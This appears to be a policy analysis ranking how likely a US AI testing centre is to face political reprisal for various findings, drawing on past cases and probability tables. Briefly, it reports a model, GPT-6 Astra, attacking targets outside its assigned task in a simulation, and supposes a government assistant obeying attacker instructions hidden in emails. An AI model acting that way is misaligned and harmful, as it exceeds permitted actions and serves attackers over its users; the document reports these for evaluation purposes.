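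In the 1995 case, the retaliation came through Congress, and the findings had not embarrassed a president. In December 1994 the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, a small federal body that funded studies of which treatments work, published a guideline advising that most patients with acute back pain recover without surgery. Spine surgeons feared that insurers would stop paying for operations. Some of them founded a lobbying group to get Congress to abolish the agency, and a maker of spinal screws sued over the guideline and lost.

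Republicans had just taken control of Congress and were looking for agencies to close, and in 1995 House Republicans moved to end this one's funding. Doctors' associations, researchers and some Republicans defended it. It survived with about a fifth less money, stopped producing clinical guidelines, and was renamed in 1999. Most histories come from health researchers who liked the agency and tend to blame the surgeons most. Its association with President Clinton's failed health plan also hurt the agency, and a Congress looking for savings might have cut it anyway. There is probably an even chance that the guideline was a main reason for the attack.

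### The cases compared

The table separates the two intelligence removals. "Time" runs from the finding, or from when officials first had reason to expect one, to the first attempt at punishment.

| Body | Finding or expected finding | Whom it hurt | Time | Lever | Official reason | Defenders | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E, 2025 | Possible faults in Golden Dome | Trump, contractors | 4 weeks | Job cuts, new acting head, end of contractor support | Redundant work, $300 million in savings | Democrats, former officials, a Republican-led Senate panel | Legal duties, a third to a half of the civilian posts |
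| GAO, 2025 | Illegal withholding of funds | The White House | 1 month | Proposed 49% budget cut | Fiscal restraint | Democrats, a few conservatives | The whole budget |
| National Intelligence Council, 2025 | Venezuela probably not directing a gang | Trump's case for deportations | 5 weeks | Dismissal of both leaders, move to Gabbard's office | Ending "weaponization" | Democrats | The council and the published assessment |
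| DIA, 2025 | Strikes delayed Iran by months | Trump, Hegseth | 2 months | Dismissal of the director | Loss of confidence | Democrats | The agency |
| Vehicle-automation staff, 2025 | Faults in Tesla's software | Tesla | 4 months | Dismissal of recent hires | Government-wide job cuts | Safety campaigners | The investigations |
| Health-research agency, 1995 | Most back pain heals without surgery | Surgeons, implant makers | About 6 months | Proposed abolition, then a cut of about a fifth | Balancing the budget | Doctors' groups, researchers, some Republicans | The agency, without its guidelines |

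The dismissals took effect within days, and nobody with the power to reverse them did so quickly. The two attempts to retaliate through appropriations failed or were scaled back in Congress. CAISI's director and staff work for the executive branch, so they are exposed to dismissal, the faster and more reliable form of retaliation, as happened to Collin Burns in April 2026.

### Two biases in the record

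These cases are well known because they ended in reprisals. A search for reprisals will find officials who were dismissed and offices that were gutted, but it will miss auditors whose damning reports drew only a polite reply and a promise to do better. The cases can therefore show how reprisals work, but not how often they follow an unwelcome finding.

Most unwelcome findings bring no reprisal. The F-35 fighter is a useful comparison. The programme will cost about $1.6 trillion, and GAO and DOT&E publicly described its faults every year for more than 20 years. Nobody is known to have cut either body in response. Defence officials blocked GAO's F-35 report only in 2026, by marking it as controlled information. Someone who had studied only the table would have expected interference with the testers and auditors of such a large project much sooner.

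GAO publishes several hundred reports in a typical year, and in many of them it tells a department that it is wasting money or breaking its own rules. At about 700 a year, it would have published 7,000 in the decade before the 2025 bill. One group of findings, the rulings on withheld funds, led to a serious attempt to cut GAO's budget. If one report in ten embarrassed somebody who could hurt GAO, that is roughly one attempt for every 700 unwelcome reports.

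That rate is too low for CAISI. GAO has a large staff and a head whom the president can't fire, and members of Congress use its work every week. The health-research agency's record suggests a higher rate, since one of the 19 guidelines it published nearly ended the agency. Each guideline suggested that some group of doctors might be doing too much of something profitable, and CAISI's reports on named models are more like those guidelines than like an audit of Army warehouses. With only one such case in 19, though, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 25%.

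The short intervals in the table may also be misleading, because observers connect a dismissal with a finding when the two are close together. If a minister waits a year and then lets a contract lapse, the press is unlikely to report it as retaliation, so slow reprisals are probably more common than the table implies. The four cases from 2025 are also not independent, because one administration was responsible for nearly all of them. They are good evidence of how Washington may treat CAISI under that administration, but much weaker evidence of how London may treat the UK institute.

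### What recurs

The most dangerous findings in this record are those that contradict a leader's own claim. Four of the six rows involve this risk. Both intelligence cases did, as did GAO's rulings against the president's claimed power over spending. In the fourth, the first honest test of Golden Dome could have contradicted Trump's promise to finish the system within his term.

To see how much it raises the risk, compare how common the feature is among reprisals with how common it is among unwelcome findings in general:

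relative risk = share of reprisals with the feature ÷ share of unwelcome findings with it

If one unwelcome finding in twenty directly contradicts a president, such a finding is about 13 times as likely to provoke retaliation as the average unwelcome finding, since (4/6) ÷ (1/20) is about 13. Applying that ratio to GAO's rate of 1 in 700 gives a risk of roughly 1 in 50. The one in twenty is a guess, and the four in six is probably too high because quarrels with presidents get more press than quarrels with under-secretaries. If the true share is one in three instead of four in six, the risk falls to about 1 in 100. GAO is the best-protected body on the list, so these figures are better read as a floor for CAISI's risk than as an estimate.

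Testers of a flagship project can face retaliation before they have found anything. DOT&E had not tested Golden Dome and had only followed the rule for expensive programmes. The F-35 was far larger, but it had passed through several administrations, and no president had to answer for it alone. The risk to testers therefore seems to depend less on a project's size than on whether a particular leader is personally responsible for it and has promised to deliver it by a certain date.

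An organised industry that loses money reacts differently from an embarrassed politician. The surgeons took months, needed allies in Congress and got less than they wanted, but they ended the guidelines permanently. The car-safety case shows that observers can easily suspect industry influence where there may be none. Neither case involved anything close to the direct access to the White House that several AI developers have.

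Defenders seem to affect how much of a body survives an attack more than whether the attack happens. DOT&E had senators, former officials and a 42-year-old statute on its side, and Hegseth still emptied most of its offices within months. Its defenders helped afterwards, with the audit and the new duty to fund the office properly. The National Intelligence Council's leaders had no organised constituency and never got their jobs back. The exception is an attack that needs a vote, which defenders can defeat.

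All six episodes in the table began within eight months of a new president taking office or a new majority taking control of Congress. Newcomers have grudges, little experience of working with the body in question, and a mandate to cut something. That probably explains part of what looks like anger over particular findings. A report that caused no trouble when it was published could therefore cause trouble soon after the next change of power.

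## The candidate findings ranked by risk of reprisal

The ranking below covers CAISI under President Trump to the end of 2028. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and voters choose a new president in November 2028. Until then, CAISI will answer to the administration that refocused it in 2025 and stopped its reports in 2026.

Each percentage is a judgement of the chance that CAISI would lose its director, work, funding or right to publish within a year, mainly because it had published one clear finding of that kind.

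| Rank | Finding | Most likely reprisal | Chance if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A specific claim by the president or a cabinet member is false | Removal of the director | 25–45% |
| 2 | An AI system that the government relies on is unsafe | Classification of all such work | 20–40% |
| 3 | A model close to the president's allies is politically slanted | Ban on the subject, removal of those responsible | 15–45% |
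| 4 | A favoured American developer's model should not ship | Quiet replacement of the director | 15–35% |
| 5 | The September 2026 White House accord is not working | Halt to reports on the subject | 10–30% |
| 6 | A rival country has caught up | Delay, or an order to change the comparison | 5–15% |
| 7 | AI models in general have dangerous capabilities | Transfer of the work to a security agency | 3–10% |
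| 8 | A disfavoured developer's model has serious flaws | Removal of the director, if the company regains favour | 1–4% |
| 9 | A foreign model has serious flaws | Delay, if the report also embarrasses American models | Below 1% |

A report that fits two types, such as one on a favoured company's model that also contradicts a cabinet member, belongs in the higher of the two rows.

### Findings that embarrass people in power

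Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the heads of the National Intelligence Council after their assessment contradicted the president's case for deportations, and CAISI's director would be just as easy to remove. A test can contradict an official's claim only if the claim is specific enough, however. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times, but a cyber test could hardly embarrass him on that point, because his own administration has restricted models for fear of hacking. Howard Lutnick is more exposed because he took public credit for clearing Fable 5. If CAISI later reported that the approved safeguards had failed, it would embarrass the official who controls its publications.

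Test results often contradict politicians without consequences. Nobody is known to have complained when CAISI's DeepSeek V4 Pro report undercut Lutnick's talk of American dominance. The range in the table applies only to findings that contradict a claim a leader still defends and opponents would immediately quote back. For findings that contradict a vague boast, the risk is probably closer to the 1 in 50 that GAO's record suggests.

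The closest precedent for retaliation over a finding that a government system is unsafe is Pete Hegseth's cut to the Pentagon's weapons testers, which probably had much to do with Golden Dome. If CAISI found that an assistant used across the Pentagon obeyed instructions that an attacker had hidden in emails, Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, would both have reason to object. Both also sit on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, where Michael is a vice chair, according to Hindustan Times. They could ask for all later tests of government systems to be secret.

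Part of that secrecy would be justified, because a conscientious official would also withhold an exploitable fault until it was fixed. Publishing faults doesn't always bring reprisal either. Testers and auditors published the F-35 fighter's faults for more than 20 years and kept their budgets. Testers seem to be at risk mainly when a particular leader has promised that the system will work, so this finding ranks second.

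The risk of reprisal is hardest to estimate for a finding of political slant, because there is no comparable case and nobody has asked CAISI to test for it. If CAISI published a test showing that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured Republicans, officials could easily justify punishing CAISI, since the subject is outside the mandate Lutnick gave it. They would probably ban such tests, as House Republicans tried to do with GAO's rulings on withheld money, and remove whoever had approved the test.

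CAISI would have a defence, because Trump's own procurement order requires politically neutral models. Measures of slant are easy to dispute, so officials might ridicule the method and leave the centre alone.

### Favoured companies and the September accord

A serious, unfixed fault in a favoured developer's model carries about a one-in-four risk of reprisal. A finding that the model should not ship is at least as provocative, because every week of delay costs the company money. Developers also have a new way to dispute findings. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting independent evaluation firms, but the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. A company with a favourable private evaluation could argue that CAISI's test was wrong. The White House could then replace the director for poor work without objecting to the finding.

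The events of June 2026 are weak evidence of a lower risk. OpenAI accepted the White House's limits on GPT-5.6, so a friendly company may tolerate a restriction on security grounds. But CAISI played only a minor part in that decision and published nothing about the model, so the episode shows little about how either side would react to a public finding.

Trump announced the accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times. At the announcement, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry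 accord*). Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the arrangement, according to the Associated Press.

A government laboratory could test the promise about hacking. The day before the announcement, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its assigned task in a simulation. If CAISI ran a similar test on models released in 2027 and found no improvement, the result would be evidence for regulation, which Vance presented the accord as a way to avoid. The most likely reprisal is an order to stop publishing tests of how agents behave, since officials would want to keep the cyber and biological work. The nearest precedent is GAO's rulings, in which it also judged whether a promise about government conduct had been kept.

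However, no single test could prove that the accord had failed, because it sets no threshold and the companies promised only to work on the problem. Officials could therefore say that a bad result showed why the accord was needed. The administration might also change its mind about regulation. The charter of the Super Intelligence Force proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times.

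### Findings that somebody wants to quote

A report that China had caught up would contradict Lutnick, but other officials would find it useful. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He could use the finding to argue for urgency. But Trump has publicly given the Force the job of keeping America ahead, so by 2028 a finding of parity would also count against Clayton. Officials would probably prefer to delay the report or have CAISI compare the Chinese model with an unreleased American one.

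Warnings that frontier models in general are dangerous have so far helped testers more than they have hurt them. AISI received another £120 million after a summer of such warnings. The Force's review covers biosecurity, the water supply and energy infrastructure, so a CAISI report on AI-assisted attacks on water plants would fit its agenda. Officials might then give the work to the NSA, as they did with benchmarking cyber abilities in June. That would harm CAISI, but security or competition between offices would usually explain it better than anger at the finding. The 3–10% range excludes such cases, and the chance that CAISI loses the work for any reason is several times higher.

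The main risk in publishing flaws in a disfavoured developer's model is that the developer may later regain favour. Anthropic's standing changed several times in 2026, and a director who had criticised the company in the spring might find its allies in charge by autumn. A finding that cleared such a company while it was still out of favour would be much riskier, with about a one in ten chance of reprisal.

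Reports on foreign models are the least likely to provoke reprisal, as Lutnick's delight at the DeepSeek evaluation showed. The exception is a finding that a Chinese model was safer than an American one, which has about a one-in-five chance of provoking it. American companies that build products on Chinese models might dislike a damaging report, but few would want to defend DeepSeek to the White House.

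### From provocation to visible reprisal

The ranking assumes that the finding comes out. To estimate how often outsiders will actually see a reprisal, a forecaster has to multiply three numbers: the chance that CAISI makes the finding at all, the chance that the public learns of it through publication or a leak, and the chance of a reprisal if it does. For an unsafe government system over the next two years, reasonable values are 50%, 20% and 30%:

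0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03

The result is a 3% chance of a visible reprisal. The table shows the same calculation for the other findings, using a value near the middle of each range in the ranking.

| Finding | CAISI makes it | It comes out | Reprisal follows | Visible reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's claim is false | 40% | 15% | 35% | 2.1% |
| Government system is unsafe | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3.0% |
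| Ally's model is slanted | 5% | 10% | 30% | 0.15% |
| Favoured developer's model should not ship | 60% | 10% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Accord is not working | 30% | 15% | 20% | 0.9% |
| Rival has caught up | 30% | 50% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities in general | 95% | 40% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Disfavoured developer's model is flawed | 70% | 50% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Foreign model is flawed | 95% | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

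A finding of political slant in an ally's model would be among the most provocative, but it is the least likely to lead to visible reprisal, less likely even than a finding of flaws in foreign models. This is because CAISI will almost certainly never run the test, and its superiors would probably stop the report if it did. Someone counting reprisals in 2029 might therefore wrongly conclude that political slant was a safe subject.

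The last column adds up to about 12%, a rough estimate of the chance that at least one published finding brings a visible reprisal by the end of 2028. The estimate is slightly too high because the rows overlap, but it is also too low because it counts only one finding of each kind, and CAISI may publish several reports a year on foreign models.

Halving any one of the three numbers halves the result, but some of the numbers are more uncertain than others. For the unsafe government system, raising the chance of a reprisal from 20% to 40%, its whole range, raises the result only from 2% to 4%. Nobody outside the government knows how often CAISI's superiors withhold results. If the chance that the finding comes out could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the result could be anywhere from 0.75% to 7.5%. Better information about how often reports are withheld would therefore improve the forecast more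 than better information about how likely officials are to retaliate.

The probabilities also affect one another, because testers and their superiors withhold more when they expect worse consequences. If the chance of a reprisal doubled to 60% and fear cut the chance of publication to 5%, the overall chance of a visible reprisal would halve to 1.5%, even though the danger to CAISI had doubled.

Officials can also punish a testing body for a result the public never sees. If one in twenty withheld findings about government systems led to a quiet dismissal or transfer, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 2%. This is two-thirds of the visible risk, and outsiders would see only a change of staff.

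### Why the budget is an unlikely weapon

Congress has given CAISI about $10 million in each of the last three years, according to FedScoop. That is roughly half a percent of the $1.847 billion it gave NIST for 2026. Abolishing the centre would save almost nothing and would require a vote, which would give the centre's supporters a chance to ask what it had found. Those supporters include Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

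Controlling publication requires no money and no vote, and the June 2026 instruction may still be in force. Removing a director is nearly as easy. If the White House disliked how Arvind Raman, the acting director, handled a report, it could replace him with a permanent director. Critics in Congress have already been asking it to name one, so outsiders would have trouble recognising the move as a reprisal.

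Losing a director can also do much the same damage as a budget cut. Kratsios said the government needs to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning short periods of public service. People who expect to stay only a year or two will not wait long for a new director or permission to publish, so the centre would shrink even if its budget stayed the same.

If a reprisal comes, there is perhaps a 45% chance that its main form will be control of publication, 30% a change of director or senior staff, 20% a transfer of work to another office, and 5% a funding cut. A cut to NIST in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence of retaliation. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) reports that the administration requested a deep cut to the agency for that year and an end to its support programme for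 small manufacturers. Both that request and the House committee's smaller cut predate the June halt.

### What could shift the odds

Democratic committee chairs in the new Congress will be able to hold hearings and demand documents, so a withheld finding is more likely to come out. Maria Cantwell, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, is the incoming chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter *The Topline* (2026). Her support may not protect the centre's staff. A finding that first appears at a hostile hearing could look to the White House like an attack by its own employees. The National Intelligence Council's leaders lost their jobs soon after their assessment became public.

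On balance, Democratic control probably makes visible reprisals more likely. If it raises the chance that a finding about a government system becomes public from 20% to 30%, the risk of a visible reprisal rises from 3% to 4.5%. Fear of hearings would have to make officials a third less likely to retaliate to cancel out that increase.

A stopgap law keeps most of the government at 2026 spending levels until 11 December. By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office has since sent Congress a list of exceptions for another stopgap, which would last until 31 March and leave the final bills to the new majorities. The exceptions Akin mentions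 include warships, a moon programme and $5 billion for Golden Dome. Unless Congress also makes an exception for CAISI, the centre will probably have to wait until spring for the increase the administration requested.

The centre's parent agency is in a worse position. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed $1.3 billion for NIST, $547 million less than in 2026. The reduction is about 55 times CAISI's budget, so the centre could lose staff or equipment through general cuts, even if nobody intended to punish it. Steptoe also thought a government shutdown in December was increasingly possible. A shutdown would interrupt CAISI's work for reasons unrelated to any finding.

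The risk of reprisal depends more on two disputes over who controls spending than on the spending totals. Representative Rosa DeLauro and Senator Patty Murray, who are due to lead the appropriations committees, want to restrict "pocket rescissions", in which a president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the financial year that it expires before Congress can decide. DeLauro also wants to block a proposed White House budget rule that she says would give political appointees much more control over spending. If the rule takes effect, an appointee may be able to hold up CAISI's money with little publicity, and the 5% estimate for reprisal through funding should rise to perhaps 15%. If Congress blocks the rule and sets a minimum for CAISI's funding where the law now says "up to", funding will hardly be usable as a punishment.

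The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to Trump. *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) dates his announcement to 4 October, which would make the report due on 1 February 2027. If the 120 days started when Trump formally established the group, which the White House had confirmed by early November, the deadline could be as late as early March.

The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If it calls for compulsory reporting of incidents, the risk of reprisal against CAISI for publishing evidence that the accord was not working might fall from 20% to about 5%, because that evidence would support the president's new policy. If the report declares the accord a success, the risk might rise to 30%, because a later CAISI finding that the accord was not working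 would also contradict the Force.

The membership makes the second outcome somewhat more likely. Clayton expects AI governance to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. David Sacks, who argued in July for a hands-off approach, takes part as an outsider. He also serves on the president's technology advisory council, which is writing its own report on AI risks. But the charter mentions compulsory reporting, so at least some of those involved probably haven't ruled it out. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

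**A law for CAISI.** Three proposals would give the centre a legal basis, and they differ in ways that affect the ranking.

| Proposal | Money authorised | Provisions that affect the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's House bill | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Cap on expert hiring; possible study of making the centre a separate agency |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Large developers must report serious safety incidents |
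| Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate | Unclear | Red-teaming capabilities; standards for detecting and watermarking AI content |

In support of his bill, Obernolte argues that the centre needs a long-term mission because it is "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Under the text that the House Science Committee (2026) considered, the Commerce secretary could study whether to move the centre within the department or make it a separate agency. A separate agency would probably have its own budget line and a more prominent head, which would make punishing it more visible.

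The draft act, which Trahan and Obernolte co-wrote, would also stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That provision makes the act harder to pass than a bill about the centre alone. The act's incident reports would give CAISI or another agency evidence about whether the accord was working, even if nobody ran a test. A centre with $100 million a year would have more to lose from a budget cut than one with $10 million.

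The Senate bill would bring back watermarking, which the refocusing removed. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that the bill would have NIST develop watermarking standards. Two of the sponsors are Republicans. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee by voice vote in 2024 and went no further.

Kratsios also supports a legal basis, but in January he wanted CAISI to focus on standards. A law with that focus could protect the centre from reprisals by reducing what it finds. A duty to publish results, by contrast, would probably make visible reprisals more common at first. If such a duty raised the chance that a finding about a government system became public from 20% to 80%, the risk of a visible reprisal would rise from 3% to 12%, unless the law also protected the director. None of the three proposals, as described in the press,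 includes such a duty. There is perhaps a 40% chance that Congress gives CAISI a legal basis by the end of 2028, and a 10% chance that the law requires it to publish its findings on American models.

### Under a different government

The top two findings would probably stay near the top under almost any government, because leaders of any party dislike being contradicted and depend on systems that can fail. The middle of the list would change most from one government to another.

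A White House that wanted to regulate AI would welcome proof that voluntary promises had failed, and it would probably lift the restrictions on studying discrimination and misinformation. Its testers would run more risk of reprisal if they found that a new safety rule had no effect, or that models were less dangerous than the president had claimed. It might also favour different companies. Publishing the faults of Anthropic, which hired several of Biden's AI officials, could become awkward.

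Most of these findings already carry a low risk of reprisal in London. The riskiest for AISI would be a serious fault in a system that British ministers use, followed by reassuring evidence about loss of control. A report that China had caught up with America would not embarrass the British government. A report that the White House accord was not working would help Burnham argue for his own international agreement, but AISI could lose access to an American model as a result.

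The ranking for Britain would change if it had a large AI developer of its own that ministers had funded and praised. A finding that this company's model should not be released would contradict a leader, embarrass a favoured company and possibly expose a fault in a system that ministries used. It would rank first, and probably carry a higher risk of reprisal than anything CAISI could say about OpenAI.
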